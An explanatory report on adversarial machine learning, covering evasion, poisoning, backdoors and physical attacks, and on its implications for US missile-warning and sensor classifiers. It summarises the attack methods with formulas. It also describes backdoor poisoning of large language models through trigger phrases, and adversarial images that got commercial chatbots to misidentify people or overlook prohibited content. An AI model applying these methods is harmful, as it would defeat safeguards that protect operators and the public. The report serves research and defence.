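# What adversarial machine learning research implies for military sensor and early-warning classifiers

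## Missile-warning classifiers and the ways to attack them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning systems behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. Researchers in the field usually study classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or a radar return, to one of several categories. Since 2012 they have shown that altering a classifier's inputs or training data can make it err, sometimes with changes that a human would not notice. Armed forces use or want classifiers to sort data from cameras, radars and missile-warning satellites. Whether someone could make a military classifier report an attack that is not happening, or miss one that is, depends partly on the classifier and partly on the sensors, software and people around it.

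### Scores and thresholds

A classifier derives its rules from training data, a large set of examples with known answers. For missile warning, one example might be a record of how a bright spot moved across a satellite's field of view, labeled "missile" or "not a missile". Given a new record, the trained classifier computes a score, say between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold that its designers or operators have chosen. If the threshold is 0.7, the classifier labels a record that scores 0.8 a missile.

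A classifier can report a target that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a missed detection). Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch a faint launch that scored 0.6, but also every glint of sunlight with the same score. Raising it above 0.6 would exclude those glints but miss the launch. A single threshold could avoid both errors only if the scores of real missiles never overlapped with those of everything else.

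The same trade-off appears in American military procedure. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a redacted 2011 document from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Under that instruction, the rate of mistaken reports can be adjusted, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Strategic warning, which concerns a nuclear attack on North America, has to be unambiguous. But theatre warning concerns shorter-range missiles fired at forces in a region, where flight times are so brief that commanders prefer a fast report and accept more false ones.

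Engineers measure a classifier's error rates at a given threshold by averaging over a set of test inputs. An attacker may choose an input unlike any in that set, so a low measured error rate is weak evidence about how the classifier would perform under attack.

### Kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a classifier that is already trained and in use, so that the input's score crosses the threshold without the threshold itself changing. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a tank crew might fix patterned panels to the hull so that a drone's image classifier labels the tank as a truck.

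A poisoning attack alters a classifier's training data, which changes how it scores later inputs. Someone with access to an archive of satellite records could relabel some real launches as false, and a classifier trained on the archive might then dismiss similar launches. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the classifier err only when a chosen trigger appears. A classifier with a backdoor might recognise tanks correctly throughout its acceptance tests but fail on tanks with a certain mark painted on the turret.

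Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An army that captured a drone and copied its recognition software could mount a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the classifier. A black-box attack is made without access to the classifier's internals. For example, a navy might know only that a rival's patrol aircraft sort ships by their radar images, and test disguises by watching which ships the aircraft follow.

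A black-box attacker can also exploit transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. Suppose a state wants to hide its vehicles from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a radar on a moving platform that combines many echoes into a detailed image of the ground. The state could train its own classifier on public SAR images, find a disguise that fools that classifier, and hope the disguise also fools the rival's automatic target recognition (ATR) software, which identifies objects such as vehicles in sensor data.

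A claim that an attack "works" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In one threat model for missile warning, a foreign state has never seen the American software, can change the flight path and heat output of its own rockets, and wants a real launch to pass for a false detection. In another, a contractor's employee can edit the training data and wants operators to see launches that never took place. An experiment relevant to the employee's attack may be irrelevant to the foreign state's.

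Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that would also mislead a person or a warning system with no machine learning. If someone burned fuel to give off the same heat as a rocket engine, an analyst looking at the raw infrared image could be as wrong as the classifier. An adversarial example exploits the particular rules that a model has learned, so an analyst looking at the same image may see nothing resembling a missile. Human review is therefore a better safeguard against adversarial examples than against spoofing, provided that the reviewer looks at the sensor data and not just the classifier's output.

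### The American warning chain

Infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot plume from a missile's engine against the background of the Earth, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The main satellites today belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* lists six in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each keeps a fixed part of the globe in view. Two more active sensors ride on host satellites in elongated orbits that cover the far north, with another two in reserve. The Space Force retired the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

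A single hot spot is weak evidence of a missile, because the older satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, and the STRATCOM instruction lists aurora and solar glare among the sources of noise. Software therefore links detections from successive images into a track, a record of how an object moved and how bright it was. SBIRS does this on the ground. The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body building a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, plans to do part of it in space. According to GAO, a processor on each tracking satellite will pick out potential missiles in the raw image, form two-dimensional tracks and send them to the ground. Satellites in low orbit move fast relative to the surface, which makes it harder to separate a missile from background clutter.

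Ground radars then look for objects in flight. A missile's plume lasts only while its engine burns, but the missile still reflects radio waves afterwards. In 2011 the American network included large warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Hayes reports that STRATCOM determines the threat level of a possible missile event detected from space by checking one kind of sensor against a physically different kind, which it calls "dual phenomenology". Anyone trying to fake a convincing attack on North America would have to account for both kinds of sensor.

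Operators assess the result before it goes to national leaders. The instruction divides their work into distinguishing a missile launch or nuclear explosion from noise, judging whether it threatens the United States or its interests, and notifying command centres. A missile and space staff correlates the sources and makes a recommendation to the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian organisation. The commander then validates the event and warns both governments. Hayes cautions that newer procedures may have replaced those of 2011, though he thinks the basic design still holds. Theatre warning follows a shorter path, in which some satellite data goes directly to regional forces for local processing.

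A false track arises early in this chain, when software links hot spots into something that might be a missile, before any warning would reach the president. Operators routinely dismiss false tracks, and a mistaken indication of attack has gone much further only rarely, including a few times during the Cold War.

### Machine learning in the processing of tracks

The best-documented use of machine learning in the chain is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a track-sorting program that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. Sodders (2023), in the Space Force release *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, explained that the program was needed because personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply only five or six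 real events a month.

The algorithms analyse dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classify it as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 past tracks, the method could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives the figure as 70 per cent and calls the software a "concept"; neither source explains the difference. Even an 80 per cent cut would leave 240 false tracks for each real one, so a track that passed the filter would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being a missile.

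The more important result for safety is that no real event was lost, but it is hard to weigh because Sodders does not say how many real events the study included. If the mix matched the operational one, about 83 of 100,000 tracks were real. With zero losses among 83, the true loss rate could still be up to about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The study also used archived tracks, so it measured performance on ordinary data and did not test against an opponent shaping a missile's flight to resemble a false track.

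The harm a misled filter could do depends on what happens to the tracks it rejects, and public accounts differ on this. Sodders wrote of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that some tracks would never reach a screen. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET that the software would mark a track as unlikely to be a real missile but still show it to the operator, who would decide. On Stengel's account, if an evasion attack made a real launch look false, the operator would still see the launch, but with a misleading label. If the software instead removed rejected tracks, the same attack could hide the launch at this stage, and operators would have to learn of it from another sensor.

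An attacker who wants to cause a false warning gains less from targeting the filter, which sorts tracks that other software has already formed and cannot create a new one. If a false track got past it, the operator would have one more to dismiss, as before the filter existed, although an operator who had come to trust the filter might take that track more seriously. Poisoning is a separate concern. Northrop Grumman trains the software on archived SBIRS tracks, so anyone who controls the labels in that archive has some control over the filter, and Stengel said the company would add data as other countries developed new weapons.

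The Space Force planned to accept the software by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software would go into the SBIRS ground stations and begin operational use that year. Neither the Space Force nor the company appears to have announced that this happened, so its status is unknown.

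Another route for machine learning into missile warning is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the new ground system for SBIRS and its successors. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operational use on 23 September 2025. Its developer, SciTec (2025), said that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system more sensitive, so that it can detect stealthier threats sooner. Announcements by Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command, the Space Force bodies that use and buy the system, mention better accuracy and faster processing but not AI. SciTec's phrase is a marketing description and doesn't show whether a learned classifier decides which hot spots become tracks or does some lesser job. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks.

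### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The Pentagon now wants software that does much more than sort the tracks from one satellite system. In its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, invited companies to propose prototypes by 24 September 2026. DIU wants AI-based tools that combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. Combining data from several sensors into one judgement is called sensor fusion. The tools should also attribute events to particular weapons or actors, and tell apart objects that are close together even when the data are poor.

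DIU set a limit of five seconds, with a goal of two, between the arrival of data and a user being able to see or query the result. This limit does not cover the time a person takes to decide. Alerts must carry confidence scores and support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In common usage, an analyst in the loop must act before an alert has any effect, while a human on the loop supervises and can step in. An automated workflow passes the alert to the next machine without waiting for a person. DIU asks for direct links to automated command-and-control software as well as displays for operators. In the solicitation, DIU does not say which decisions the military would automate, and it does not mention nuclear weapons or the release of any weapon.

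Fusion could make an attack harder, because a false signal in one source may conflict with the others, but it also adds inputs that an attacker might alter. DIU requires the software to show its reasoning and the origin of its data, which would help an analyst trace a suspicious alert to its source. Vendors must also document their models and training data for government evaluation. The security requirements cover access control, the protection of classified data and known software vulnerabilities. They do not mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data, although the government could add tests for these later.

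The solicitation is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, not of what it operates. Industry is moving the same way. Peck (2026) noted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that Northrop Grumman had joined with the AI company Camgian in July 2026 to bring AI into air and missile defence.

### What is not public

The public accounts of False Track Reduction and FORGE do not include the type of model, the threshold or the error rates in service, and they describe no test against a deliberate attack. This secrecy hinders attackers, who would have to attack the model as a black box. It also prevents outside researchers from checking whether an attack that succeeds in a laboratory would succeed against these systems.

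Even less is known about Russia and China. Both have warning satellites and radars, but neither is known to have published warning procedures as detailed as the STRATCOM instruction, or to have disclosed whether a trained classifier helps sort its detections. American planners therefore have little public evidence on whether either country uses a classifier that might mistake something harmless for an attack.

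## Laboratory attacks on images and training data, and the defences tried

Most evidence on evasion and poisoning comes from experiments on public image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels wide, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and ImageNet contains larger photographs of many more things. Anyone can download these collections and repeat an experiment, but none resembles what a warning satellite records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out standard terms for the attacks and defences.

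### Searching for a small change

The usual target is a neural network, a classifier made of layers of simple units. Training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection between the units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a wrong class of their choice.

Write x for the image, l for the wrong label and r for the change. The researchers wanted the smallest r for which the network would label x + r as l, with every pixel staying between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised

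c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is large when the network gives l a low score. The first term penalises big changes and the second penalises missing the chosen label. By varying c, they found a small change that still produced the wrong label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported small alterations that caused errors on every image tried, on every network tested. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled altered photographs as ostriches, although a person could hardly see the alterations. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero, whereas random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51 per cent. A developer who tested a classifier only against random noise would miss this weakness.

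The adversarial examples also transferred to other networks, though unevenly. Szegedy's team split 60,000 MNIST digits in half, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and trained a third network on the second half. Examples made against one of the first-half networks fooled the other 26 per cent of the time (the reverse attack worked 6 per cent of the time). The same examples fooled the second-half network 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random noise of similar strength. When the team enlarged the changes to about 0.1 per pixel, the success rates rose to 98 per cent against the other first-half network and 43 per cent against the second-half network.

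A state that hopes to fool a rival's classifier by training its own on public radar images faces a task at least as hard as the harder of these two. Its task is probably harder still, because both halves of MNIST came from the same collection, while the state's images and the rival's may not have.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the number of pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the weights average 0.02 in size, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, which is two or three brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one, so every change pushes the score the same way. Each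 pixel contributes 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 on average, and all 10,000 together shift the score by 2.

An attacker can shift a linear classifier's score by ε·m·n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average weight size and n the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight size of 0.02, changes of 0.01 can shift the score by 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only about 0.02 if the weights are all about the same size. A shift of 2 can change the classification, because the standard logistic function converts a score of −1 to 0.27 and a score of +1 to 0.73, enough to cross a threshold of 0.7. With 100 pixels and the same weights, the attacker could shift the score by only 0.02, so the argument is weaker for inputs that consist of a few dozen numbers.

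Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow's team argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their formula for an altered image x′ is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here J is the network's loss for the correct label. The gradient ∇J lists how steeply J rises or falls as each pixel brightens, and the sign function keeps only whether J rises or falls. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. This takes one calculation, whereas Szegedy's method needed a search.

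With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the formula produced an error rate of 99.9 per cent in a simple linear classifier and 89.4 per cent in a more complex network. People can see a change that large but still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixels, the error rate was 87.15 per cent. The complex MNIST network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. A confidence score, which DIU wants attached to every alert, is therefore poor protection against an adversarial example.

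The formula works, but later evidence contradicts the theory behind it. If networks were as linear as Goodfellow's team supposed, an image and its adversarial version would lie in a single region where the network's output changes linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the output changes slope more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

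### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can reach the training data can also add examples that increase the classifier's errors. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) did this to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. They copied an image from one class, gave it the other class's label and added it to the training set. They then calculated which small change to that image would most increase the classifier's errors on a separate set of images, made the change, retrained the classifier and repeated these steps until the errors stopped growing.

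The experiments used pairs of MNIST digits and 100 training images. In the runs that Biggio's team presented in detail, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. In one run, a 7 labelled "1" gradually came to look more like a 1, which would make the false label harder for a person to notice.

However, one image in 100 is a large share of a training set, and the attackers knew all the other images. Biggio's team called that assumption generally unrealistic, but suggested that an attacker could use similar data instead. The victim would also have a good chance of noticing, since any ordinary acceptance test would reveal an error rate of 15 per cent.

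Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a street-sign classifier with a backdoor that made it classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. On ordinary test images, a backdoored network could perform as well as the best networks without a backdoor. The backdoor could also survive retraining for another task, in which case accuracy fell by an average of 25 per cent when the trigger was present. The attacker in this study controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest contractor might.

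An outsider first has to get samples into the training data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) noted that this is difficult when people curate the dataset, and showed that poisoning also works on uncurated data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) showed that outsiders may also have an opening when operators retrain a classifier on data collected while it is in use, as some do. A filter that learns from new missile launches would be an example of such a classifier.

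### How few samples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, took about the same number of documents across the dataset sizes tested. Researchers had previously expressed the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data, which made large datasets look safer. The team trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison was 0.00016 per cent of the training text. With 100 documents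 the attack failed, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor (the learned response to the trigger). These experiments used text, so they provide little direct evidence about classifiers of sensor data.

Experiments on small image classifiers provide evidence closer to sensors. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, one poisoned training sample is enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data but must know its size and range of values, the type of model and the training method. In their tests, one poisoned sample among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images made a network give the attacker's chosen answer, "vehicle" or "animal", for every image that carried the trigger.

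On CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as large as the largest ordinary image, measured by the combined size of all pixel values, so a camera probably could not record it. Peinemann's team did not study whether a defender could detect the poison.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be to achieve a given success rate when a fraction π of the data is poisoned. For a model that only reweights fixed features of its input, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong. For a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, it scales as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. They derived this for a single artificial neuron, then confirmed on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing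 images that feature learning lowers the required strength.

In the same theory, poisoning reduces accuracy on clean inputs only in proportion to π², which is tiny when π is small. The position of the poisoned samples also matters. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reported that relabelling a few samples near the boundary between classes can move that boundary with little effect on the rest of the model.

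### The record of defences

The most durable defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and train the classifier to label them correctly. When Goodfellow's team tried it on MNIST, the error rate under their own attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise instead left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent.

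Madry and colleagues later made the method stronger. For each training image x with correct label y, they searched for the most damaging change δ within a limit ε, then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the result:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Many other defences appeared stronger but later failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but had no mathematical proof. Seven made the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step through which an attacker could not calculate it. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. By approximating the missing gradients, Athalye's team defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.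 A model trained with Madry's adversarial training, one of the other two defences, still classified 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got around all 13 published defences they examined, though nearly all had already faced some adaptive attack. They used well-known tools and found that most of the defences added no robustness.

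Tramèr's team chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, and did not claim that the underlying techniques were worthless. The lesson for a military buyer is that a developer's own test of a defence is weak evidence, even when the developer has tried to think like an attacker.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that reviewers now expect defences to be almost perfect but judge attack papers more leniently, which discourages work on defences and may exaggerate the danger. That complaint is fair for attacks with unrealistic assumptions, but it doesn't apply to the defences that failed under conditions their own designers had chosen.

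### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. In randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* (2026) credits to Cohen and colleagues, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. With two classes, if the noise has standard deviation σ and a proportion p of noisy copies receive the winning label, the answer cannot change within a distance of

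R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, R is about 0.32. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixels has a size of 1. The guarantee would not cover the attack in the worked example above. More noise can extend it, but also makes the images harder to classify.

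The proof covers only changes within R, the certified size. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how Ghiasi and colleagues made larger changes that were still hard to see, and the classifier attached a valid-looking certificate to the wrong answer. A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also receive one.

Defences tuned to one kind of change may also fail against another. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When they counted the worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

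### Robustness scores in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, using a standard set of four attack methods. Where figures were available, it also reported how much less accurate each model was on unattacked inputs than a conventionally trained network of identical design.

| Images and permitted change | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean cost |
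|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the per-pixel test classified 75.28 per cent of images correctly under attack, up from 47 per cent for Madry's model in 2018 under nearly the same limit on pixel changes. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6 per cent, 5.9 points below that of the best conventional model. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so a better one may exist by now. A stronger attack could lower the scores, so they are upper limits on true robustness.

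### Why researchers still call the problem unsolved

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offered a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. By one measure, real photographs of cats vary in only about 10 of these dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060. Another measure puts the real photographs at about 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills nearly the whole space, and a photograph of a dog is never far from it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions far larger than the set of real photographs.

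The pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers showed only in a simplified mathematical model that larger regions cause fragility. They also generated the cat images by adjusting random noise until the network classified it as a cat with high confidence, so some of the variety in the samples may come from the noise.

In March 2026 Salvatore's team described adversarial examples as a "decade long unsolved problem", judging models against human vision, which such small changes do not fool. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) called visual robustness "still largely unsolved". With a method about a decade old, Zhang's team altered images to fool publicly available models and then used them in black-box attacks on commercial AI systems, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In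 hundreds of attempts to make six systems misidentify people or overlook prohibited content, the success rate ranged from 22 to 100 per cent.

Zhang's team attribute this success to visual features the public and commercial models share. A classifier trained on secret infrared or radar data may share fewer features with any public model, which would make transfer harder.

Writing about backdoors in September 2026, Seddik and Seddik said that securing AI systems "remains an open challenge". They meant in particular that defenders lack sound estimates of how much poisoned data and how strong a trigger an attacker needs. None of these researchers claimed that every classifier fails or that defences are useless.

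### Stored data and real scenes

In almost all of these experiments the attacker edited a stored file. Szegedy's team could set any pixel to any permitted value, and the network received exactly the numbers they had calculated. An insider or intruder who could alter files between a sensor and its classifier would have the same control, but might also have simpler ways to cause a false warning.

A foreign military usually controls only the scene, such as the paint on a vehicle or the heat of a fire. The sensor blurs that scene, adds noise and records it from an angle the attacker did not choose, and other software processes the result before it reaches the classifier. A change of two brightness steps in 255 could easily disappear in the process. An attacker can plan for some of this distortion, however, as Eykholt and colleagues did when they fooled a road-sign classifier with stickers on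 real stop signs. Most of the poisoning experiments begin with the false samples already in the training set, though getting them there may be the hardest part for an outsider.

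## Tests through real cameras, infrared sensors and radar

In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene instead of the stored data. A printed pattern looks smaller from farther away, until the camera can no longer resolve its details, and it looks compressed when viewed at an angle. Weather and lighting alter its colours, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour a computer can calculate. Software then crops and resizes the image before classifying it, and may compare the result with those from earlier frames.

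### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed patterns to survive these changes. They photographed stop signs from various distances and angles and in different light, then varied the cropping and brightness by computer. Next they searched for one pattern that would fool a classifier across all the images. In simplified form, they minimised

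λ·|M·δ| + printing error + average over i of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), l)

Here xᵢ is one image of the sign, δ is the pattern and l is the intended wrong label. The mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales it to match the sign's position in image i. The printing-error term penalises colours that a printer cannot match. The rest resembles Szegedy's formula, which fitted each change to a single image.

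The team tested the patterns on two classifiers they had built, one trained on American signs and the other on German signs plus American stop signs. For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier reported the speed-limit sign the team had chosen.

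| Classifier | Alteration to the stop sign | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Printed poster covering the sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| American signs | Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | not reported |
| Mainly German signs | Black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

These were white-box attacks, and the team cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had when they designed the pattern. When they cropped less carefully, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in about 70 per cent of images on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the other. The tests also omitted detection, the step in which a car finds the sign in a street scene before classifying it.

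### Commercial cars and drones

Attacks of this kind have done much worse against commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four models, and 28 of the 30 combinations they tested failed.

They also found that hiding a sign is harder than faking one. Commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent detection in almost every frame, while a fake sign needs to be detected only briefly. If an attack hid a sign in 90 per cent of frames and errors in different frames were independent, the chance of hiding it through 20 frames would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real chance may be higher, but a per-frame success rate can still make an attack look more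 effective than it is.

Some camera drones follow a person automatically. Their software draws a box around the person in each frame, and if the box shrinks, as it would if the person walked away, the drone flies closer. In *FlyTrap*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas. The patterns made the software draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approached the person holding the umbrella.

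In the white-box tests, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella rather than flying it, stopping when the box had regained its original size, as the flight software would. Two of the patterns brought the drone within half a metre of the umbrella every time, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres.

The team also tested three commercial drones, ten flights each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never within half a metre. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which normally follow at about 2 metres, came within half a metre in six and eight flights respectively.

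Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones, and it looked roughly like a standing person. On recorded video, this pattern scored 42.0 per cent against the tracking model the team had designed it for, while a plain photograph of the person being followed scored 46.3 per cent. The reported flights did not include an umbrella with a photograph on it. The drones may therefore have been following a picture of a person, which would be closer to spoofing than to an adversarial example.

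Checking consistency between frames did not reliably stop the white-box attack. One published defence looks for bounding boxes that change shape in ways a pedestrian's would not. On recorded video, it flagged 60.7 per cent of the original attacks, but only 2.8 per cent after Xie's team redesigned the patterns to keep the box's shape plausible.

### Heat and radar signals

A thermal camera records heat, so a printed pattern may be invisible to it. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) used a thermal camera to film people carrying a board fitted with small hot bulbs. The board cut the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, by about 34 per cent. A blank board of the same size cut it by about 15 per cent by covering part of the person, so the arrangement of bulbs accounted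 for a little over half of the effect.

Experiments on radar signals have often been carried out only on digital data. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) attacked neural networks that recognise human gestures from radar recordings, and succeeded both with and without access to the networks' internals. In one case they changed the classification by altering only the padding, the filler that makes recordings equal in length. A person moving in front of the radar could not alter the padding, so that attack would require access to the computer.

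### Patches on a Jeep

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether such attacks would be practical in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from American cameras, radar and radio interception.

The first experiment used Goodfellow's method on a small CIFAR-10 classifier to measure how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. A white-box attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent. An attacker with neither the training data nor the network's design still reduced it to 18 per cent, so secrecy gave the defender little protection in this digital test.

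The team took three models that find vehicles in aerial images and designed colourful patches with full knowledge of each model. Detection fell to nearly zero when they inserted the patches digitally into the image collections used to train the models. The result was different in a physical test, in which they fixed printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route through high desert, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet.

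At about 100 feet, the patches still disrupted detection. In one example, a model detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. The digital and physical results aren't exactly comparable, because the digital test did not use the Jeep footage and two of the models had not been trained on desert scenes. One of those two often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

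The RAND team estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against long-range surveillance. That figure depends on the camera, since a powerful lens far away can record as much detail as a wide lens nearby. The team's argument about video depends less on such assumptions. Even if a patch fooled the detector in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video recorded at 30 frames a second, if its errors were independent from frame to frame. Software could join those detections into a track.

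### Why radar attacks use reflectors

Synthetic aperture radar uses microwaves. The radar that produced a widely used set of vehicle images operates at 9.6 gigahertz, where the waves are about 3 centimetres long. A coat of ordinary paint is far thinner than that and barely changes the echo, so a painted pattern that shows clearly in a photograph would not appear in the radar image. Radar-absorbing paint exists, but the RAND team thought it too expensive for most things on the ground.

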